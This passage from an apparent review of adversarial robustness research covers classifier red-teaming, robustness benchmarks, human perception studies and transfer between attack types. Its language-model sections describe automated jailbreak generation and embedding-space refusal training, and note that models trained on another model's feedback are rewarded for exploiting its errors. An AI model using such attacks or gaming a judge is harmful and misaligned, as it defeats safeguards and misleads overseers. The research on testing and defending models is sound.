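| Injuries missed in ordinary samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training was meant to produce a classifier that never failed. Attacks took about twice as long to find afterwards, and performance on ordinary text did not suffer, but it did not measurably improve either. With only two misses in 2,447, the test was too small to detect a modest improvement.

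A few months later, Redwood Research's team wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they had fallen well short of their target and that their first announcement had been too positive. One of them had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by some nonsense about patrol vehicles. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury.

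The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. They had retrained it only once during the last round of attacks, so the contractors could keep repeating the same tricks. They also thought the model was too small. For these reasons, they did not regard the project as proof that the approach fails.

They noticed another problem with having no bound. The contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they naturally wrote borderline cases. In one, a character's remark only hints that someone's throat was cut the day before. Human judges also find such cases the hardest, so a search for the classifier's worst errors tends to find inputs whose correct label is least certain.

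### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

A network that has to be right on any input must also do something sensible with the vast majority of possible images, which look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues measured how networks treat this space. For each class, they consider the set of all images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, and they sample it as follows:

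1. Start from an image of pure random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the class, say "cat", and change the pixels to raise it.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9, then stop and keep the image.

They estimate the dimension of the set from many such samples. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance λ of the samples along each of their principal directions:

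dimension = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

Three directions with equal variance give a dimension of 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the dimension is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction.

Each class of a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The dataset's real photographs of a class had a dimension of about 10, or about 20 by a second measure based on the distances between neighbouring samples. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the dimension was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The set of images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as the set that matched a string of random letters, and samples from both looked like noise.

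Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues describe the mismatch between networks and people as exponential. They propose that this mismatch gives rise to adversarial examples. If the "cat" set nearly fills image space, every photograph of a dog is close to some image that the network confidently calls a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. As they had predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and random images were further from sets of lower dimension. For the most robust networks, the dimension fell to about 250. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the "deer" set had a dimension of only 80, and random samples from it looked like deer. They conclude that nobody will solve adversarial examples without first reducing these dimensions to those of human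 concepts.

### Correlation and cause

The correlation is clear, but the case that high dimension causes fragility is weaker. Salvatore and colleagues support it with a toy model in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes a term (D − d)/6, where D is the number of pixel values and d is the ellipsoid's dimension. The squared distance falls from about 500 at low d to about 50 at full dimension, so dimension can matter. But a perturbation within the standard ℓ∞ radius has a squared length of at most about 3, so an attacker usually can't reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. The sets of ordinary networks are much closer than that, and something other than their dimension must account for the difference.

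The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Pure noise has a dimension of nearly 3,072. If a tiny step from noise makes a network 90% confident, the sampler stops there, and the sample's dimension is almost as high as that of pure noise. If the network needs a larger change, the sampler moves further from the noise and is more likely to produce something with structure. Short distances and high dimensions would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

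The threshold of 0.9 also means different things for different networks. On photographs they label correctly, robust networks typically give the right class a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it more than 95%. An image that passes the threshold is therefore unusually extreme for a robust network but fairly typical for an ordinary one.

Adversarial training could also lower the dimension and raise robustness independently. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to change the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues count this in their favour, since the pattern appeared without anyone looking for it, but it also means that nobody has changed the dimension alone and measured the effect on robust accuracy. One of their networks suggests that dimension and robustness are only loosely related in the middle of the range. Its robust accuracy was 43%, far above the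 0% of an ordinary network, yet its "frog" set had a dimension of 3,016.

The comparison with people also needs some care, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs in a dataset, not all the images that people would call a cat. A clear photograph of a cat is still one after someone adds faint noise in any of 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, the set of images people would call a cat therefore has full dimension too, but it is extremely thin in most directions, and the participation ratio largely ignores those.

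The experiment does show that ordinary networks give confident answers to noise almost everywhere in image space. Neither the bounded definition nor the bird-or-bicycle contest penalises this, because noise has no correct label. A full account of correct behaviour on any input would have to cover inputs with no right answer, and abstaining is the obvious candidate for what a model should do with them.

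### Language models

The case for an unbounded requirement is strongest for text, which has no equivalent of a pixel change too faint to see. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Ziegler and colleagues note that many researchers had nevertheless attacked language models with small edits that they assumed would not change the correct answer.

People who jailbreak a chatbot do not keep their changes to the input within a fixed bound. The doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) therefore treats image perturbations and jailbreaks as separate problems with separate methods. One of its attacks has a language model write prompts and revise them until one works. On average, this took 34 seconds and cost about three cents.

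Some defences bring the norm ball back by moving it inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, before processing it. Nobody can type a vector that falls between two words, but a developer with access to the model can feed it one. A typical method of this kind, which researchers call continuous or embedding-space adversarial training, works like this:

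1. Convert a harmful request into its vectors.
2. Use gradients to find a small change to the vectors, within a norm bound, that makes a harmful reply more likely.
3. Train the model to refuse despite the change.
4. Mix in ordinary requests, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

This is the min-max objective with a different allowed set. Its main advantage is that it is faster than searching for adversarial prompts during training, because gradients work well on vectors but poorly on words. Related methods perturb values in the model's deeper layers. Some versions published since 2025 also train on real adversarial prompts, because a ball around one phrasing of a request may not contain the phrasings that attackers use.

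Using a ball again means assuming that every point in it keeps the original label, and here that assumption is harder to check. People can look at an altered photograph and say what they see, but a vector between words corresponds to no text they could read. Developers simply assume that it still represents a harmful request. The method has to be judged by how well the trained model resists real prompts.

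### A judge for every input

The main objection to the unbounded requirement is that someone has to supply O(x) for every new input. Inside a ball, the original label can be reused, which makes automatic training, large benchmarks and proofs possible. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assume that, during training, an overseer can recognise a catastrophe in any new example. They expect this to be feasible for tens of thousands of outputs but not for the hundreds of millions that a model might produce in use.

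Requiring correct behaviour on any input also makes proof harder. A certificate for a ball only has to show that the model's answer stays constant within it, which is a precise mathematical statement. Proving that a model never describes an injury would require a formal definition of injury, which nobody has.

Using another model as the judge saves labour, but the judge is then open to attack too. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023) argues that training schemes in which one model gives feedback to another are especially sensitive to this, because the training rewards the second model for exploiting the first one's errors. Someone also has to check the judges, and Robey's thesis compares six automated ones on 100 prompts and replies, treating the majority verdict of three human experts as the truth. Rando and colleagues make a similar complaint about jailbreak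 research in general.

The objection is weaker for testing than for training. A tester needs a verdict only on inputs where an attacker claims to have found a mistake, and the contest's organisers thought that ten images per team per day was manageable. But adversarial training needs new examples in every round. Redwood Research's team ran into this difficulty, and after the injury project they moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically.

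Diochnos and colleagues separate the definition of robustness from the methods used to estimate it, so a researcher can adopt the error-region definition as the goal and still use the original label as a stand-in where no judge is available. The quality of that stand-in depends on how often an allowed change alters what people see.

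## Do the allowed changes keep the label?

Scoring a classifier against the original label does little harm if people would still give that label to nearly every image in the ball. Researchers often assume they would. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) offers human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, on the grounds that small perturbations do not affect what people see. The assumption fails for many handwritten digits at the usual MNIST radius of 0.3. The evidence is mixed for colour photographs, where the standard radii are roughly ten to twenty times smaller.

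### Distances between labelled images

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. If that distance is more than 2ε, the ε-balls around the two images do not overlap, so no altered image could have come from both. The table gives the smallest distances.

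| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. Yang and colleagues left out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is well above 2ε. Their radii for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are about a third of the usual 0.3 and 4/255, but the distances are also more than twice those usual radii.

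They then proved that such data allow a perfect classifier. Suppose images of different classes are always more than 2r apart. A perturbation of size r or less leaves an image within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore labels every unaltered image correctly and keeps that label under any such perturbation. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, and that current training methods cause the conflict between them.

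The proof shows that a classifier could keep the original label throughout every ball, but it doesn't show that people would give all those images that label. It relies on distances between existing images, and nearly all the images in a ball are ones nobody has ever made. At 8/255, each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so a ball holds up to 17^3,072 images, or about 10^3,780, compared with 60,000 in the whole dataset.

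On MNIST, allowed changes can alter a digit's label even though training digits with different labels are far apart. Any two such digits differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel, but when Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand without changing any pixel by more than 0.3, people gave 26% of the edited digits a new label. The distance between training digits doesn't rule this out, because the edited digits were not in the dataset.

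Large separations are also easy to get in the ℓ∞ norm, because a single bright background pixel can put two otherwise similar pictures far apart. Yang and colleagues caution that they measured particular datasets, not all the images those datasets represent. They write that photographs of dogs that look like cats may well exist, but rarely appear in standard datasets because those datasets are clean.

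### Where robust accuracy levels off

Bartoldson and colleagues came at the question from the opposite direction. Their forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90% rests on a formula for the loss L on the test images, which they fitted to their training runs. For ideal synthetic data, the formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink slowly. Halving the first takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the second takes about 20 times as much data. The 0.48 never shrinks. In their runs, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was close to 1.26 − 0.75L, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

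One explanation for the leftover loss is that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their labels. But the loss could also come from a limit of the training method or the type of network. The formula can't separate these explanations, because all the runs used the same kind of training and network. The 90% figure is also a long extrapolation from networks that reached 74% at best. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, which leaves a loss of 0.52. The same conversion would then put the limit at about 87%.

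### The images that beat the best model

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the images themselves explained their best network's failures. Under AutoAttack, the network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, labelled the attacked version of each of these images. They chose from the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

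On average, the people gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 right, which gives a human accuracy of

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4 gave the original label to 1,160 of the images, for 85.31% on the same assumption.

Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses and some of the wrong ones carelessness, so Bartoldson and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which images were at fault. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid adversarial images, meaning that they no longer showed the class they were scored against. Without the invalid ones, the network's score rises from 73.71% to

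7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

On 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same label as the network. The correct label for these images had apparently changed, so the network's answer was wrongly scored as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the rest as ambiguous, with no clear object of the original class. The label-preservation assumption therefore appears to fail for some photographs at 8/255, although only about 3% of the test set showed a clear change from one class to another.

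The estimates are rough. All three people were on the team and knew the images had been attacked. They also made mistakes on the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images, which implies 85% to 89% on the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. They would therefore have missed some 300 to 400 of these images without any attack, so the attack accounts for only about six of the nine and a half points by which people fell short of 100%.

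The choice of images also matters. The team labelled only the network's failures, not its 7,371 successes, so throwing out invalid images could only raise its score. If some of the attacked images behind those successes had also stopped showing the original class, the network's unchanged answer would be an over-invariance error that the benchmark counted as a success. AutoAttack searched for images that would fool a network, and a search for images that would change people's labels might find label changes in many more balls. The list of 727 images is also specific to one network, because an attack on another network would produce different images.

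Even if we take the figures at face value, invalid images account for only 28% of the failures. The network misclassified the other 1,902 images even though the labellers could still recognise the original class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the finding but rightly attributes the plateau only "partly" to images that also fool people.

The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like a dog, or something between the two, after the weaker ten-step attack used in training. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call it a horse. This is only one example, but it suggests that cleaning up the test set would not be enough.

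### Nudging people's choices

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have tested more directly how perturbations affect people. Their results can seem contradictory, largely because a perturbation can influence a person's choice without changing what they would call the picture.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed ImageNet photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, then flashed random patterns to cut off further processing. The participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations came from attacks on ten networks at once and had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, eight times the standard ImageNet radius. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with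 the picture.

Participants made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference held for 22 of 35 participants on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance.

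Elsayed and colleagues relied on the label-preservation assumption, so these results do not count against it. They chose perturbations that generally left the class clear to anyone with time to look, and for that reason said they had fooled people without changing the true class.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. An attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", for example, and participants had to pick the more cat-like one. The photograph itself might show an omelette, so its real content could not decide the answer.

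At 2/255, people picked the attacker's version 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was statistically reliable, grew with the size of the perturbation, and averaged about six percentage points over all four sizes. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations picked the attacker's version 85.3% of the time at 2/255.

A preference of 52% suggests that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but it has almost no bearing on the label. Everyone in the experiment could presumably still see an omelette, and people made relatively few errors, even at 16/255, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single attacked images. At 32/255, with no time limit, people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for flipped perturbations. The researchers acknowledge that the larger perturbations may simply have hidden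 useful parts of the picture.

### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got a far larger effect by attacking adversarially trained networks. They made perturbations with these networks and with an ordinary one, then showed the perturbed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds. Participants chose from nine classes, including dog, bird, frog and crab.

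Perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 from an ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Perturbations of the same length from a network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause.

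This looks much more like a change of label than the 52% preference does. It isn't conclusive, because participants never had more than a second and had to pick one of the nine classes even if they recognised nothing. The perturbation was also large. A length of 30 on images of this size changes each value by about 20 brightness steps if the attacker spreads it evenly. The longest perturbation that fits in an ℓ∞ ball has a length of about 12 at a radius of 8/255 and about 6 at the standard ImageNet radius of 4/255. However, people already chose the attacker's class 10% of the time when targeted perturbations had a length of 9.

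Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each photograph with real pictures of the target class. That method reached the 10% mark only when the perturbation had a length of 47. A picture that people see as a frog can therefore be much closer to a photograph of a dog than any blend with existing frog photographs suggests. This is the weakness in reasoning from Yang and colleagues' distances.

The choice of network matters so much because an ordinary network responds to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attack can change its answer without touching anything a person would use. Adversarial training removes much of that sensitivity, so an attack has to alter features that people also use, such as outlines and textures. Salvatore and colleagues found that random samples from the "deer" set of one very robust network looked like deer. If this explanation is right, invalid images become more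 common as networks become more robust. The original label would then be a good substitute for the human label when a benchmark tests a fragile network, but a worse one when it tests the most robust networks.

### The dispute over an ensemble defence

An argument about one defence in 2024 and 2025 turned on exactly this point. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a network will be robust if successful attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Their defence has three parts:

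1. The network receives several copies of the picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and small random shifts added.
2. Small classifiers read a prediction from many of the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier ones unconvinced.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It rescales the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then uses a middling or third-highest score for each class where most ensembles would use the average. An attacker therefore gains little by fooling one layer very badly.

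Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, above the best published scores. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could interpret.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) has two versions. The first, by Zhang (not the Zhang who developed TRADES) and three co-authors, reported that a tailored attack reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. But the attack had a bug, which Fort documented in January 2025 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in rounds, and each round limited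 the change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after twenty.

Zhang and Tramèr, one of the co-authors, acknowledged the mistake. The corrected version adds results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had been testing the defence separately. This time the team saved the attacked images to disk and scored them with a separate program. The table shows the results of their PGD attack as accuracy in per cent. From the fourth row on, each row adds something to the attack in the row above.

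| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then reuse the images | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average the gradient over repeated random runs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and runs, different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Combining this with Schlarmann's attack gave 10.9% and 13.6%. The random noise and the CrossMax rule had kept AutoAttack from finding useful gradients, and each improvement to the attack partly overcame this problem. The test used only 100 images per dataset, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be sampling error.

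Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the network that used all 54 layers. That is higher than 14% but less than half of the original 48%. Fort's more interesting reply was that when attacks within the bound succeed, they "not infrequently" persuade people too. A lecture audience in Lausanne saw attacked images of a house and a stretch of sea, and chose from a short list of classes. Most called the house a road, and the audience consistently called the sea a mountain, as the network had.

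Two pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) had already shown how much such results depend on the options offered. People often seemed to agree with networks about adversarial images because they made educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. When the study controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. It did not test attacks on this defence, so it is not evidence that Fort's audience was guessing, but it does show why the test needed more options.

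Fort's point could be true of some images and the defence could still be weaker than AutoAttack indicated. For its accuracy under attack to rise from 11% back to AutoAttack's 62%, successful attacks would need to have changed the human label to the network's new answer on about 51 of every 100 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues found about three such images in 100 for a much more robust network. Zhang and colleagues looked at some of their own attacked images and found that a few perturbations made sense, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others did not. They conclude that interpretable attacks don't guarantee robustness. Neither side had people label a full set of the attacked images, so nobody knows how much of the drop was due to changed labels.

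### A study that would settle it

The label-preservation assumption appears to fail for at least some images, and how often it fails at each standard radius is an open question. None of these experiments measures this rate, but a larger one could with existing methods.

A test of whether the allowed changes keep the label would start from a random sample of test images, including those on which networks succeed under attack. Each image would appear unaltered, with random noise, after attacks on an ordinary network and on several robust ones, and after a deliberate search for a version that people would label differently. The deliberate search matters most because attacks on networks alone could badly underestimate how often the allowed changes alter the label. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, hand editing changed the human label far more often than an automated search did.

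The raters should come from outside the research team and not know which version they are seeing. Each should see only one version of any picture, for as long as they like. They should be able to choose any class in the dataset, "something else" or "cannot tell". The researchers would decide in advance how much agreement counts as a new label (Tramèr and colleagues used 70%) and report new labels separately from images that people can no longer recognise. Comparing the answers for each attacked picture with those for the unaltered one would exclude mistakes that people make even without the attack.

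With 1,000 images, a true failure rate of 5% would be measured at between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Six versions of each image and ten raters per version would take 60,000 judgements, or 600 people labelling 100 pictures each. That is not many more people than the several hundred who took part in each of Veerabadran and colleagues' online experiments. A high rate of label changes would show that the radius is too large for benchmarks to keep using the original label. A low rate would be reassuring only as far as the deliberate search was good, since a better search could find label changes that it missed.

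## Does robustness to small changes extend to other changes?

Even if every image in the ball keeps its label, a network that classifies them all correctly could still fail on a tilted picture, a foggy road or an attack invented after its training. Rando and colleagues defend the norm ball as a toy problem. That defence is much stronger if the robustness, or at least the method, carries over to other changes. Researchers have tested this by training networks on one kind of change and attacking them with another.

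### A larger radius

Adversarial training gives some protection against perturbations larger than those used in training, but this protection fades quickly as the perturbations grow. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 47.5% at that radius and 28.1% at 12/255. The robust accuracy of a second network, trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, fell from 66.7% to 34.7% when the attack radius doubled.

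The fall is more abrupt on MNIST. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 applies brightness thresholds, which would explain this. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) located these thresholds at about 0.3 and 0.7. Background pixels start at 0, so a change of up to 0.3 cannot push them past the lower threshold, but a change of 0.4 can. However, changes of 0.4 can often turn one digit into another, so failure at that size is not always a fault.

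### Another norm

Tramèr and Boneh also used the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. They trained each MNIST network against attacks in one norm, then tested it against attacks in all three. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column counts only the digits that the network classified correctly under every attack.

| Training | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | All three |
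|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |

Robustness carried over between ℓ1 and ℓ2 but not between either of them and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, however, it carried over mainly from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. A network trained on ℓ1 changes scored 66.2% against them and 53.4% against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. A network trained on those ℓ∞ changes scored 71.0% against them but only 16.4% against ℓ1 changes.

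### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each picture, and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

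| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much worse at handling shifts and hardly affected rotations. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference either way.

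Gradient search was also poor at finding these attacks. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a gradient search over angles and shifts left accuracy at 62.7%, while taking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues therefore replaced PGD in the training loop with the worst of ten random tries, which raised accuracy against the full grid to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10. So the min-max method worked for rotations and shifts, even though ℓ∞ robustness had not carried over to them.

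### A model in which one robustness rules out another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has one strong feature and d faint ones:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d each come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

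If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η is 0.03. A single faint feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every faint feature towards the other class and move the mean of their sum from 300 to −300. This attacker can barely change x₀, so a classifier that relies on x₀ resists the attack. An attacker with an ℓ1 radius of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1 but can change the sum by only 2, so a classifier that relies on the sum resists this second attack.

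The theorem states that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is what it would get by always answering +1. The proof is short:

1. Take an example from class +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker subtract 2η from each faint feature. The strong feature still looks like class +1, while the faint ones now look like class −1.
2. Take an example from class −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip x₀. Again the strong feature looks like class +1 and the faint ones look like class −1.
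3. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier answers +1 equally often on both. If it does so with probability p, its accuracy is p on the altered +1 examples and 1 − p on the altered −1 examples.
4. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over both classes, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and accuracy under the ℓ1 attack add up to 1. Stronger attacks within the same bounds can only lower the total.

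A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. The features now form a grid, and the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, which hides it among the faint features. The average error over this attack and the ℓ∞ attack is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

Step 3 also limits how far the result applies to photographs. The theorem covers every labeller, including a person. If the same altered input can come from either class, nobody who sees only that input can reliably name the original label, so the label-preservation assumption cannot hold for both attacks. But people can still read a digit after a slight shift or faint noise, so the theorem gives no reason to think a network could not do the same. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real images.

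### Training on several kinds at once

Training on several kinds of change works but loses some accuracy. For each image, Tramèr and Boneh generated one attack of each kind and trained on whichever gave the highest loss. If the kinds did not conflict, the resulting network could match specialist networks, each trained on one kind of change. Its accuracy against all the attacks together could then be as high as that of the weakest specialist on its own attack. The table compares that ceiling with the accuracy they achieved, in per cent.

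| Dataset and kinds of change | Ceiling | Achieved | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8 | 52.4 | not tested |
| MNIST: ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 91.4 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, rotations and shifts | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 |

The shortfall is five to eight points except in the first row, where thresholds like those described above kept the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks from getting useful gradients during training. The last column shows results for an attacker who splits the budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted ℓ∞ change. Splitting is most effective when it combines pixel changes with movement. A defender would therefore have to train on combinations as well, and the computation needed for training already grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

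### Attacks left out of training

No developer can list every attack in advance, so Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on attacks they had not been trained on. They wrote programs that add snow, fog or striped noise to a picture and use gradients to arrange it as harmfully as possible. Their score is a network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy among networks trained on that attack, so a network that scores 100 matches the best of them. The table shows the results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet as the training radius grew.

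| ℓ∞ radius in training | Unaltered accuracy (%) | Score on ℓ∞ | Average score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At small radii, robustness clearly carries over. As the radius grows from 8/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score keeps rising while the score on unseen attacks falls, so someone measuring only ℓ∞ robustness would mistake this for progress. Training on ℓ2 changes does better, with an average of up to 50.7. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together reaches 50.9 but takes twice the computation.

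In an expanded 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used eight attacks, including wood-grain patterns, pixelation and overlaid coloured polygons, and checked with human participants that the pictures kept their meaning. On the full ImageNet dataset, a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, averaged 1.6% accuracy against these attacks. Adversarial training raised this to 10.0% with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and to 13.9% with an ℓ2 radius of 5.

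The highest average, 27.7%, came from DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge set of unlabelled images without adversarial training. Another large network averaged 19.2% although its accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack was zero. These comparisons favour the bigger networks, and a vision transformer with ℓ∞ training came close to DINOv2 at 25.8%. But they show that a network can become more robust to unseen attacks without becoming more robust within the norm ball. An attacker who can also make small pixel changes would still defeat such a network, so these results don't refute the argument that norm-ball robustness is necessary.

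Combining the two approaches can also work better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on unseen attacks was 15.0% with a data augmentation method called PixMix, 37.3% with ℓ∞ training at 4/255, and 45.1% with both.

### A bound and the penalty it suggests

Dai and colleagues asked how much a network's loss can grow when the attacker's real set of altered images, T, is larger than the set used in training, S. They treat the network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g, and measure how far the features can move:

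V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

T(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker can make. Dai and colleagues call V the variation, and prove that

(worst loss over T) − (worst loss over S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

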